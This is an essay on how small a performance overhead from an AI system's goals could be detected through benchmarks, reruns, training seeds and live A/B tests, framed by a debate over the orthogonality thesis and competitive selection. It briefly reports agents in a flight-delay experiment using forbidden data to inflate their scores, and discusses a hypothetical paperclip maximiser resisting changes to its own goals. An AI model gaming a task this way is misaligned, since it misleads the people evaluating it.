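# Detecting very small performance costs in AI evaluation and in the market

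## The argument about small overheads and the statistics needed to test it

Every comparison between two AI systems is noisy. A developer deciding which version of a model to release looks at scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and may run trials on live users. A company that buys a system looks at the work it gets back and the price. Almost any of these comparisons will show a difference of ten percentage points, but noise can hide a difference of a fraction of a percent, even one that is real and permanent. Statisticians have standard tools for calculating how large a test must be to detect a difference of a given size.

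Those tools bear on a dispute about which goals advanced AI systems will end up with. Some writers expect competition to strip AI systems of any goal or value that reduces their performance. In a December 2025 talk, the AI researcher Beren Millidge described the bad outcome as a world of identical maximisers of power and reproduction, with every other value "competed away". Millidge doubts this would happen, and points to plankton, which have stayed diverse despite competing fiercely in a nearly uniform ocean. If the worry is right, even a slight reduction in performance might add up over enough rounds of competition, so it matters how small a reduction can be and still affect which systems survive.

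### The price of an arbitrary goal

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with almost any level of intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the example of a very capable machine that wants only to count the grains of sand on Boracay, and added in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility, not how easy such a machine would be to build. In *Orthogonality Thesis*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. In the weak form, an agent that pursues such a goal is possible. In the strong form, that agent also needs no complication or inefficiency beyond the difficulty of the goal itself.

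Goals might still use resources. Bostrom noted that if storing or processing part of a goal takes a lot of resources, and that part will rarely affect a decision, the agent has a reason to discard it. In the April 2026 essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, the pressure to discard such parts comes from competition with rivals rather than from the agent's own choice.

The essay grants that strange minds are possible but denies that they are a plausible result of training, self-modification and competition. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. To keep this goal as it grows more capable, the system has to keep its concept of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the physical world changes. It also has to keep valuing paperclips above everything else after working out that the goal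 was an accident of training, and reject changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive. All of this uses computing cycles, and the essay calls the total an "alignment tax". It also describes this overhead as a translation layer between what is physically there and a human-scale notion of bent wire. A rival that pursues general capability directly has no such layer to run, so the paperclip maximiser may lose to it in a ruthless enough race.

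Defenders of the thesis have an answer to part of this. Yudkowsky argues that a clever paperclip maximiser will do science as well as a curious agent would, because it can see that science leads to more paperclips later, so it suffers no disadvantage in day-to-day operations. The essay accepts that such a system could behave competitively, but replies that this leaves open whether its motives would survive repeated selection. The underlying disagreement is about whether staying devoted to paperclips takes resources that a rival can use for something else.

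A commenter under the essay objected that it argues against a claim the thesis doesn't make. According to the commenter, the thesis concerns which minds someone with a deep understanding of intelligence could build in a universe with no competitors. It doesn't say that competition favours all goals equally, which the commenter called trivially false. Yudkowsky's page supports this reading, since it describes the thesis as an assertion about "the logical design space of possible cognitive agents". But the page also says the thesis is meant to hold in practice, and allows that special difficulties in making sure an agent keeps pursuing a goal would count against it. A real overhead from maintaining a goal would therefore count slightly against the strong form of the thesis. Even if the commenter is entirely right about the thesis, the selection argument still stands, because it is a separate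 claim about what happens to systems once they compete.

The essay makes its selection argument without estimating the size of the penalty, and its reasoning would fit a penalty of 30% as well as one of 0.002%. It lists five observations that would count against the argument, such as agents with rigid, narrow targets routinely beating agents that optimise for intelligence, but none of them specifies a magnitude. This omission hardly matters if the penalty is large, but the size of a tiny penalty may decide whether the argument holds, because selection has to work through something that responds to the difference.

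### Who selects, and through what

Suppose two systems are alike except that one, the costly system, has an overhead because of the content of its goals. The overhead may be extra compute, extra time or lost performance. The other is the lean system. A selector is whoever or whatever determines which of them continues and spreads. Developers are selectors when they decide which version to release or build on, and buyers are selectors when they renew or cancel a contract. A market that rewards profit is also a selector, even if nobody in it ever compares the two systems side by side.

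Selectors could notice the overhead in several ways. They can score both systems on a benchmark or run a live A/B test, which assigns users at random to one version or the other and compares the results. Customers may find that their own work goes slightly worse, and complain or leave. The overhead may also appear on the compute bill. According to NIST's *New Report* (February 2026), the US standards agency's new guidance on benchmark statistics is meant for evaluators, practitioners, procurers and developers.

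The counter-claim to the selection argument is that an overhead too small for selectors to measure is nearly neutral, however many competitors there are. In population genetics, a variant is nearly neutral if its disadvantage is so slight that chance mostly decides whether it spreads. The counter-claim could be wrong if an overhead does harm without being measured, or if having more competitors changes the odds of being selected. Judging either possibility requires knowing how small an overhead must be for selectors to miss it.

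### Noise, power and the size of a test

The effect is the true difference between the two systems over all the tasks a selector cares about. Nobody observes it directly, so a test estimates it from a sample of tasks, and a different sample would have given a somewhat different estimate. NIST distinguishes a system's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from its accuracy on the wider set of similar questions. A selector who plans to use the system usually wants to know the second.

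The standard error is how far a measured average typically falls from the true value by chance. For a score that counts successes and failures, it is √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the success rate and n the number of tasks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, which score 65.5% and 63.0% on 5,000 mathematics questions. Each score has a standard error of 0.7 points. Miller squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root to get the standard error of the difference, which is just under one point. Galleon's 2.5-point lead is therefore about 2.6 standard errors.

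How convincing this lead is depends on how often chance alone would produce one as large. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that two equally good systems will differ by more than one standard error 32% of the time by chance, and by more than 1.96 standard errors 5% of the time. Galleon's lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors, the conventional threshold for calling a difference real. A lead of 0.2 points on the same 5,000 questions would have been about a fifth of one standard error, too small to suggest a real difference.

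The threshold limits false alarms but does not ensure that a test will detect a real difference. Power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when that difference exists, and the usual target is 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that a given test detects with the target power.

A short derivation connects these quantities. Suppose each system attempts n independent tasks, and let σ² be the variance of one observation, that is, of the result on a single task. The standard error of the difference is √(2σ²/n). If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the measured one would fall short of the threshold about half the time, because luck pushes it down as often as up. To clear the threshold in 80% of tests, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. Writing δ for the difference sought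 gives δ = 2.8 × √(2σ²/n), and solving for n gives

n ≈ 16σ²/δ² in each arm,

where an arm is one of the two groups under comparison. The exact multiplier is 15.7. Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023), in *All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing*, describe the rounded version as a widely adopted rule of thumb in both academia and industry. For outcomes that are simply success or failure, σ² is p(1−p), so a system that succeeds 70% of the time has a variance of 0.21.

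Small overheads are hard to detect because the number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference sought. Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks, and a difference a tenth as large takes a hundred times as many. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a website where 7.19% of visitors click. Detecting a 2% relative change in that rate, about 0.14 percentage points, requires over 516,000 users in each arm. The paper was checking a published study that reported a 55% improvement from rounding the corners of buttons and other elements, based on 919 visits in total.

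If the number of tasks is fixed, the same formula can be solved for δ, the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, which is about 4σ/√n. With 1,000 tasks per arm and a 70% success rate, δ is nearly six percentage points. Collecting more answers to each question can lower δ without adding tasks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a worked example of Miller's in which this cut the minimum detectable effect from 13.2% to 7.5%. A paired comparison, which scores both systems on the same tasks and analyses the differences task by task, also helps.

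Dependence between observations, by contrast, increases the sample needed. In a toy example from Zhou and colleagues, treating every visit to a website as independent gives a sample size of 1,440 visits per arm. Because the same people return and behave similarly each time, the right number is closer to 4,000. Groups of tasks from one customer or codebase raise the same problem, so the counts below, which assume independence, can be too low.

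### A 0.2% overhead, three ways

An overhead of 0.2% can mean at least three different things, and they differ enormously in how easy they are to detect.

The overhead may consist only of extra compute. For example, the lean system finishes a job with 1,000 units of compute, and the system with the overhead needs 1,002 to do it equally well. Scoring the work will never reveal the difference, however many tasks the tester runs, because the two success rates are identical. Only a selector who measures compute or pays for it could detect the overhead.

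It may instead be a direct loss of successes. Say the lean system completes 70.0% of its tasks and the costly system 69.8%, so that the costly one fails on two extra tasks in every thousand. Here σ² is 0.21 and δ is 0.002, and the formula gives 16 × 0.21 / 0.002², or 840,000 independent tasks per arm. (That is a loss of 0.2 percentage points. A relative loss of 0.2%, from 70.0% to 69.86%, would take about 1.7 million.)

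In the remaining case, both systems get the same fixed compute budget, and one uses 0.2% of it on overhead. The resulting loss of performance depends on how much performance improves with compute. If, for illustration, the success rate rises by 5 percentage points with every doubling of compute, losing 0.2% of the budget is equivalent to losing log₂(1/0.998), or about 0.0029, of a doubling. This lowers the success rate by about 0.014 percentage points, or one extra failure in roughly 7,000 tasks. Detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 160 million tasks per arm.

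The fixed-budget loss is about 14 times smaller than the direct loss of 0.2 points, and the number of tasks needed grows with the square of that ratio, hence the roughly 190-fold increase. The loss is smaller because the 0.2% overhead reduces an input that has only a weak effect on success. If doubling the budget adds only 5 points, cutting it by 0.2% has almost no effect. For that cut to lower success by 0.2 points, success would have to rise by about 69 points per doubling, which is impossible for a system already at 70%. At 5 points per doubling, a system would have to waste about 2.7% of its compute to lose 0.2 points.

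The number of tasks needed depends heavily on the assumed return of 5 points per doubling. At 10 points the test needs about 40 million tasks per arm, and at 2 points about a billion. Both are far above the 840,000 needed to detect the direct loss.

The essay's argument mostly concerns compute. A translation layer uses up cycles, and the system either uses extra cycles to make up for them or does less useful work. If the overhead is only 0.2%, a selector who looks only at success rates will detect nothing in the first case and will need about 160 million tasks per arm in the second. A direct loss of 0.2 points would therefore have to come from something other than a 0.2% drain on compute, most likely from the goal occasionally leading the system into a worse decision.

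## Benchmark scores: how small a difference they can resolve

Detecting a direct loss of 0.2 points takes 840,000 tasks per system if each system gets its own fresh tasks and attempts each one once. Many benchmarks have fewer than 1,000 tasks. A developer can reduce the number needed by giving both systems the same tasks and by running each task many times. The size of the reduction depends on where the noise comes from, and some errors remain no matter how many runs the developer does.

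### Where the noise enters

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, consists of 500 issues from software projects on GitHub. An agent reads each issue and edits the code, and automated tests check whether the edit works. The score is the percentage of issues that the agent resolves. An agent is a language model plus a scaffold (or harness), the program that gives the model its tools and determines what input it receives.

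Scores depend partly on which tasks happen to be chosen, and another 500 issues would have suited one agent slightly more and its rival slightly less. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Sida Wang, a researcher at Meta, gives the example of 100 true-or-false questions on which one model gets 50 right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to a given question, its number of correct answers has a standard deviation of about 5 over different sets of questions, so the lead of 2 is very weak evidence that the second model is better.

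Running the agent adds more randomness to the score. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so the same agent may resolve an issue on one attempt and fail on the next.

Grading can add noise too. Automated tests usually give the same verdict on the same code, but some benchmarks grade code by how fast it runs. In *Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), agents had to make 32 scientific programs run faster. Timing the same finished programs a second time changed an agent's score by about 1.5 points.

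Averaging results across tasks reduces noise quickly only if the tasks are independent. Miller, whose 2024 paper set out these methods for language models, checked this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Accounting for questions that share a passage roughly tripled the standard error, so DROP is about as precise as 1,000 independent questions would be.

### What pairing and averaging recover

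Let u be a system's chance of succeeding at a particular task. Some tasks are easy for the system, with u close to 1, and others are nearly hopeless. The variance of a single result then has two components:

total variance = variance of u across tasks + average of u(1 − u)

The variance of u across tasks is the data noise, which comes from which tasks are in the test. The average of u(1 − u) is the prediction noise, which comes from rerunning the system on the same tasks. In an example of Miller's, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The data noise is then 1/12 and the prediction noise 1/6, so two thirds of the variance is prediction noise.

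Averaging several attempts at each task reduces the prediction noise but not the data noise. In Miller's example, two attempts per task cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds.

Having both systems attempt the same tasks, called pairing, reduces the data noise, because a hard task lowers both scores and mostly drops out of the difference between them. The two systems are alike except for the overhead, so u should be nearly the same for both on almost every task, and nearly all the data noise should cancel. The prediction noise does not cancel, because chance affects each attempt independently.

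Wang measured how much the two techniques help in practice, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. One worked example uses HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and models that solve about half of them:

| Method | Standard error of the difference | Lead needed to count as real |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one attempt | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many attempts averaged | 4 points | 8 points |
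| Paired, one attempt | 4 points | 8 points |
| Paired, many attempts averaged | 1–2 points | 2–4 points |

These leads barely pass the conventional significance threshold. The minimum detectable effect at 80% power is about 1.4 times as large, or roughly 16 points with neither technique and 3 to 6 points with both.

In Wang's measurements, the variance of a paired difference on most benchmarks is close to p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is the variance of one system's results alone. An unpaired difference has twice that variance, so pairing halves the number of tasks needed. At a 70% success rate, detecting a loss of 0.2 percentage points takes about 420,000 tasks with pairing and 840,000 without.

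Prediction noise also usually makes up most of the noise that remains after pairing. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was typically less than half as large as that from prediction noise. For two versions of a coding agent that started training from the same checkpoint (a saved state of the model), it was about a sixth as large. The lean and costly systems would probably resemble each other at least as closely as those two versions.

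A tester can therefore make more attempts at each task instead of adding tasks. If the data noise cancelled completely, the 420,000 attempts could be 840 attempts at each of 500 tasks, so a benchmark's small size would no longer be an obstacle.

This only works if the overhead lowers the success rate a little on every task. If the loss comes from occasional bad decisions, they may be confined to a few kinds of work. As an extreme case, suppose the goal ruins one task in every 500 and has no effect on the rest. The average loss is still 0.2 points, but a random set of 500 tasks has a 37% chance of including none of the ruined ones. In that case, adding tasks can reveal the loss, but repeating attempts on the same tasks cannot.

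Some testers try to remove prediction noise by lowering the temperature, a setting that makes a model favour its most likely next token. Miller advises against it. Suppose a model answers some true-or-false questions correctly 60% of the time and others 40% of the time. At temperature zero, it always gets the first group right and the second group wrong. Its answers look consistent, but in Miller's example, where the chances of a correct answer are spread uniformly from 0 to 1, the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeated attempts cannot reduce it. Wang found the same trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Data noise dominated at a temperature of 0.2 and prediction noise at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

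Averaging over many attempts can also reveal differences that don't matter to a user. Wang imagines two models that have a 60% and a 61% chance of answering each of 100 true-or-false questions correctly. With enough attempts, a tester can prove that they differ. But a user who asks either model many times and takes the majority answer will get essentially every question right. When users can take a majority vote or check answers, a measurable overhead may make no difference to the final result.

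Someone comparing published scores can rarely use either technique, because developers often publish only averages. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with 14,042 questions. Of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking, three (of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points) were not significant. Chandrahas used an unpaired test, because nobody had published the models' answers to each question, and a stricter threshold, because some of the 36 possible comparisons among nine models will show large gaps by luck. Pairing would have helped, since by Wang's rule of thumb a paired test on MMLU could reliably detect a difference of about 0.7 points between models that score 89%. That is still more than three times the overhead in question, even though MMLU is one of the larger benchmarks in use.

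### Coding agents

Agents work through long chains of steps, so a small difference early in a run can affect everything after it. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured the resulting variation in scores on SWE-bench Verified. They ran three models in two scaffolds at two temperature settings, ten times each, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The lowest and highest scores across ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the configuration. The standard deviation of a full-benchmark score ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. Wang's rule gives a similar figure, about 1.5 points for an agent that solves between 30% and 70% of 500 tasks.

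Setting the temperature to zero did not make the runs identical. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how they batch and divide up the work, which can change which token the model ranks highest. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens of reasoning about an issue in Django, a web framework, before the runs diverged at the 94th. In one run it then searched a single file and put its edit in the wrong place, while in the other it searched a whole directory, found the right place and resolved the issue.

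Bjarnason and colleagues also calculated how many runs a tester needs. They treated a whole run as one observation in the sample-size formula, so σ is the standard deviation of the score from run to run. With σ at 1.5 points and the exact multiplier of 15.7, the formula gives 8.8 runs per agent for a 2-point difference and 35.3 for a 1-point difference. Rounded up, these match the paper's 9 and 36 runs.

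Detecting a difference of 0.2 points takes 25 times as many runs as detecting a difference of one point, or about 900 per arm (about 190 at the lowest standard deviation and 1,270 at the highest). This comes to 450,000 attempts, close to the 420,000 that Wang's rule gives. The 120 full runs in the experiment used 25.58 billion tokens, or 213 million each, so 900 runs would use about 190 billion tokens per arm.

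At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, that is $190,000 per arm. A large developer could spend this to settle one important question, but could hardly do so to check every small change to a model. The 900 runs would show only which system does better on these 500 tasks. The power analysis covers only prediction noise, so the comparison would miss a loss confined to kinds of work the benchmark leaves out.

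Newer agents' scores also vary between runs, especially on small benchmarks. Liu and colleagues ran two agents three times each on their 32 tasks, and the scores had standard deviations of 2.5 points for GPT-6 Astra and 4.4 points for Hy4-Preview. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, but even at 2.5 points, detecting a 0.2-point difference would take about 2,500 runs per arm. Each run allows the agent up to eight hours per task.

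A benchmark score averages over many tasks, but a company often wants an agent for one job. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied this situation with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Each agent had to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. The program was scored by AUC, the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, they ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times.

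Identical runs of a pairing had a typical standard deviation of 0.0107, while the best and worst pairings differed by only 0.0095 on average. In comparisons of three-run averages, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Telling two agents apart on the same model would have taken about 39 runs of each agent on one model and 113 on another. Even in a planned upgrade that clearly helped on average, the larger model lost to the smaller one in 28% of one-run comparisons.

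For a loss of 0.002 in AUC, which is 0.2 points on a 100-point scale, the same formula gives about 460 runs per arm. The paper's estimate for a run on one of its services is $0.08 to $1.86 at list prices, depending on the agent, so 460 runs would cost less than $900. A company with one valuable, repetitive and automatically gradable job could detect a fairly small overhead on that job, but it would learn little about any other job.

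Testers who want to save money tend to run fewer tasks once each, which makes small differences even harder to detect. Conn (2026), in *DeltaSelect*, examined a coding benchmark of 113 tasks and found only 22 for which a single run tracked the score on the whole benchmark with reasonable consistency. Conn then used a small selection of tasks to improve an agent's instructions. The estimated score rose by 5.9 points, but the test could not distinguish that rise from chance.

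### Errors that extra runs do not remove

If a flaw in the test shifts the measured difference between two systems by b points, averaging more runs reduces the noise but not the shift. The result approaches δ + b, where δ is the true difference. If δ is 0.2 points and b is 1, a thousand runs will give a precise estimate of 1.2 points instead of 0.2.

The computers that run the test can cause such a shift. Anthropic ran one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six limits on computing resources such as memory, keeping the scaffold and tasks the same. According to Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, the model scored 6 points higher with no limit than with the strictest one, a gap that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time.

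Crashes explain part of the gap. Under the strictest limit, the computer stopped any task that briefly exceeded its allotment, and 5.8% of tasks failed because of infrastructure problems, compared with 0.5% with no limit. Raising the limit to three times the allotment prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, since the agent would have failed most of those tasks anyway. Above that level, the agent began to succeed with memory-intensive methods, such as installing large software packages, and the score rose by almost 4 points. In a similar test on 227 SWE-bench problems, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points, nearly eight times the 0.2-point overhead. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the set-ups match.

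A developer can avoid much of this by running both systems on the same machines, because a shift that affects both equally cancels out when their scores are compared. It doesn't cancel out if the set-up affects the systems differently, which may happen when one has an overhead. A system that needs slightly more time or memory will hit a tight limit more often than one that doesn't. Tight limits therefore make the overhead easier to detect and generous limits make it harder, and neither setting is correct in general.

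Buyers who compare scores from different developers can't assume that the set-ups were identical. The research group Epoch AI found that changing only the scaffold moved SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. Conn reports that a change of harness on Terminal-Bench 2.1 moved GPT-5.5's score by 5.1 points and Opus 4.7's by 2.8. The company hosting a model can also affect its score, since some hosts cut off long answers or return errors, which a grader may count as failures.

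Grading errors can be just as persistent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified, and estimates that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after the audit. Some tests reject correct solutions because they check for details missing from the instructions, and others accept incomplete solutions. If a test rejects every solution, both systems always fail and the task adds nothing to the comparison. Lenient tests do more harm, because an overhead that makes a system slightly careless might show up only in requirements that the tests don't check.

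Frontier models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, an average of over 0.2 points a day. Even if the broken tasks distort these figures, an overhead of 0.2 points is tiny compared with the differences between successive models.

If a benchmark's tasks and solutions appear in a model's training data, the model may reproduce a solution from memory. OpenAI found this kind of contamination in SWE-bench Verified. The lean and costly systems would both pass a task they remembered, so that task would show no gap even if one of them did worse on new work.

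Agents also sometimes raise their scores by breaking the rules. In the main flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs, including the seven with the highest scores, used data in ways the task forbade. Removing them lowered the best score from 0.8293 to 0.7695. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka conclude that anyone who picks the top-scoring run is likely to pick one that broke the rules. When many buyers rely on the same flawed benchmark, they all make the same mistake, which limits how much competition can correct it.

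### Overheads in the trained weights

Reruns can show which of two finished systems does better, but not why. This is a problem if the overhead lies in the weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The systems with and without the overhead then come from separate training runs, and even two runs of an identical recipe produce different models. Training starts from random weights and takes the data in random order, both determined by a number called the seed.

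The measured difference between the two models is therefore the overhead plus the difference in their training luck. With more tasks and attempts, a developer can measure this sum more precisely but can't separate its parts. Wang points out that the usual averaging formula fails for training seeds, because one seed affects many answers at once, whereas the luck of a single attempt affects only one. To isolate the overhead, the developer would have to train each version several times.

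The size of this luck varies widely. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (August 2026), Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned models (trained them further) to reason in Greek. They ran one recipe three times, changing only the seed, and the scores were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, which they estimate is about twice the error from the choice of questions. The low-scoring run often failed to give its answer in the requested format, so it looks more like an occasional breakdown than ordinary variation between seeds.

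Before they ran this check, fine-tuning had barely changed the models' accuracy, and they had blamed the training data for several weeks. They built five new datasets, none of which helped. The check showed that every difference between recipes they had been interpreting was smaller than the effect of the seed. They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 training runs per version, and that a 3.2-point effect would take about 40, neither of which they could afford. With the same noise, confirming a 0.2-point overhead would take about 7,600 runs per version.

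Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, may be steadier, although the evidence is mixed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the spread in loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, for models with 300 million parameters (weights). The standard deviation was 0.0082 when both the starting weights and the order of the data varied, 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order varied. If the variances from the two causes added up, the combined standard deviation would have been about 0.0105. Almost any source of randomness seems to be enough to cause most of the variation, so fixing just one source reduces it only slightly.

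Models with similar losses can still have different benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly among 1.3-billion-parameter models trained with eight different seeds, even with the data in a fixed order. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, was relatively stable.

The most encouraging result for detecting a small overhead comes from a 3-billion-parameter model. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model benefits from training on artificial strings of brackets before ordinary text. Three training runs without the brackets, each with a different seed, averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of benchmarks, a standard deviation of about 0.25 points. If systems with and without the overhead varied that much, detecting a 0.2-point overhead would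 take about 25 training runs of each.

Comparing the two versions seed by seed was even more precise. The bracket training raised the average by 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points for the three seeds. With so little variation, a handful of paired runs might be enough to detect a 0.2-point difference, but three seeds are too few to establish how small the variation is. On a grammar test in the same experiment, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) reports that a similar technique on smaller models, including some with 154 million parameters, helped some runs and hurt others even when their settings were identical.

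For a developer who only wants the better of two finished models, training luck is as useful as any other advantage, but it can easily outweigh a small overhead. Suppose a developer trains one model with an overhead that lowers its score by 0.2 points and one without, and can measure both perfectly. If training luck has a standard deviation of 0.25 points, as it did for the 3-billion-parameter model, the model with the overhead would still come out ahead about 29% of the time.

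Repeating a training run costs as much as the original and produces a model that is no better on average. Even at 3 billion parameters, the main experiments in the bracket paper were single runs "due to compute constraints". A developer of a much larger model has an even stronger reason to spend the money on a bigger or improved run instead, especially since two or three repeats would not reveal a 0.2-point overhead if the noise were similar to that described above.

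Small models take so little compute to train that researchers can train them many times. In the modded-nanoGPT speedrun, participants train a model of 124 million parameters to a fixed loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The rules require enough runs to show, at a significance level of 1%, that the average loss reaches the target. Prime Intellect, an AI company that takes part, says another track of the contest has a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking", or winning with a lucky seed.

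A new record in OpenAI's Parameter Golf contest must similarly improve the loss by at least 0.005, with evidence at the 1% level. If the contest's runs varied by 0.008, like those of the 300-million-parameter models, a reliable test at the looser 5% level would take about 40 runs per version. Each run must finish in under ten minutes, so testing a version would take up to about seven hours on one machine.

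People do find improvements of less than 1% in this way. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), a speedrun entry from May, proposed a record of 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds, or about 0.7%. An overhead of 0.2% would add 0.16 seconds to the run. By the inverse-square rule, detecting it would take about 13 times as many runs as detecting the 0.7% gain, but each run lasts less than a minute and a half.

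It is uncertain how well small-scale results carry over to the largest models. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, trained models of several sizes from different seeds and compared their predictions during training. The larger models' predictions became more similar again late in training, but the smaller models' did not. Differences between seeds may therefore matter less at the largest scale, and detecting an overhead there might take fewer runs than the small models suggest.

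A more basic difficulty is that small models may lack the feature that causes the overhead. A change to a model's architecture affects performance at any size, so a developer can measure the effect in an 81-second run. But a model with 124 million parameters has no goal, such as making paperclips, that it must preserve while it learns physics. A model capable of having such a goal would be far larger, and training it 25 times per version would be far more expensive.

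## Live experiments on users: what A/B tests can and cannot find

A large service handles millions of real requests a day, far more than any benchmark contains. Its developer can run two systems side by side on live work and compare the results. These tests can find effects of a fraction of a percent, but only if the developer can build two versions that differ in just one respect.

### From random assignment to a decision

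Before an A/B test starts, the developer chooses a metric, such as the share of an agent's code that users keep, and fixes how long the test will run. Software randomly assigns each user to the old or the new version, and the user stays with it throughout. Because assignment is random, the two groups should be alike on average in everything else. When the test ends, the developer averages the metric in each group, divides the difference by its standard error and compares the result with a threshold, usually 1.96. The developer then releases the new version or keeps the old one.

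*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) reports that a typical test at Microsoft's search engine Bing lasted a week and had about 20 million users. Companies prefer to run tests for whole weeks because an effect can vary with the day of the week. Fixing the length in advance also stops them from ending a test as soon as one version leads by chance.

The sample-size formula from the first section, n ≈ 16σ²/δ², applies here with users in place of tasks. Let μ be the metric's mean and σ its standard deviation across users. A relative effect of 0.2% is then δ = 0.002μ, which gives

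n ≈ 16σ²/(0.002μ)² = 4 million × (σ/μ)² users in each arm.

For a yes-or-no metric with success rate p, (σ/μ)² equals (1 − p)/p. At a 70% success rate, this is 0.43, so the test needs 1.7 million users per arm. At the 7.19% click rate in the website example, it is 12.9, so the test needs about 52 million users per arm. Metrics such as messages sent or money spent often have a high σ/μ too, because a few people use a service heavily and many barely use it. With σ/μ = 2, the test needs 16 million users per arm, or 32 million in total.

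*Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (Unofficial Google Data Science, 2016) explains that even a very large service can be short of data, because the ratio of standard deviation to mean (σ/μ) is often much higher for the outcomes that matter to it than in a typical social science experiment.

Heavy users can also make the significance test inaccurate. The 1.96 threshold assumes that the measured difference, divided by its standard error, follows the normal bell curve. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption on the number of videos that users of a popular platform had published, with 100 users in one arm and 1,000 in the other. The ratio did not follow the bell curve, so the false alarm rate differed from the intended 5%. With millions of users in each arm, the averages are close enough to normal, so this problem mostly affects smaller services.

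### Using each person's past behaviour

On a benchmark, a tester can give both systems the same tasks, which cancels much of the noise. A user of a live product can't do the same piece of work with both versions, but data on the user's earlier behaviour can partly make up for this. *Improving the Sensitivity of Online Controlled Experiments by Utilizing Pre-Experiment Data* (Deng, Xu and colleagues, 2013) introduced CUPED, a method for using that data.

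Let Y be a user's metric during the test and X the same user's metric in the weeks before it. The method replaces Y with

Y − θ(X − X̄),

where X̄ is the average of X over everyone in the test and θ is a constant. If X and Y rise together, this lowers the figure for people who were already heavy users and raises it for light users. The test can't have changed what people did before it began, and random assignment makes X the same on average in both arms, so the adjustment doesn't bias the difference between them. The variance of the adjusted metric is

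σ_Y² − 2θ·cov(X, Y) + θ²σ_X².

The variance of Y − θX is smallest when θ = cov(X, Y)/σ_X². It then equals σ_Y²(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between a user's earlier behaviour X and present behaviour Y.

With ρ = 0.7, the factor 1 − ρ² is 0.51, so the 16 million users per arm fall to about 8 million. Deng and colleagues reduced variance by about 50% in Bing's experiments, so they could use half the users or half the time. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the requirement to about 3 million users per arm, but a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by only 9%. The method doesn't help with new users, who have no earlier behaviour to adjust for. It probably also helps less when measuring success on particular tasks than when measuring how much someone uses a product, since usage is more of a habit.

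### Which services are large enough

The smallest relative change that a test can reliably detect is 4(σ/μ)/√n, which comes from solving the formula for the effect. The table shows this change for σ/μ = 2 and an even split between the two versions.

| Users in the whole test | Smallest detectable change | With adjustment for earlier behaviour (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 11% | 8% |
| 1 million | 1.1% | 0.8% |
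| 20 million | 0.25% | 0.18% |
| 100 million | 0.11% | 0.08% |

An average Bing test could therefore just about detect a 0.2% effect, if it split its users evenly and adjusted for their earlier behaviour. OpenAI could easily detect the same effect in ChatGPT, because the adjusted test would need about 3% of its weekly users. ChatGPT had 500 million of them in April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A company that sells specialised software to 10,000 people couldn't reliably detect an effect smaller than 8%.

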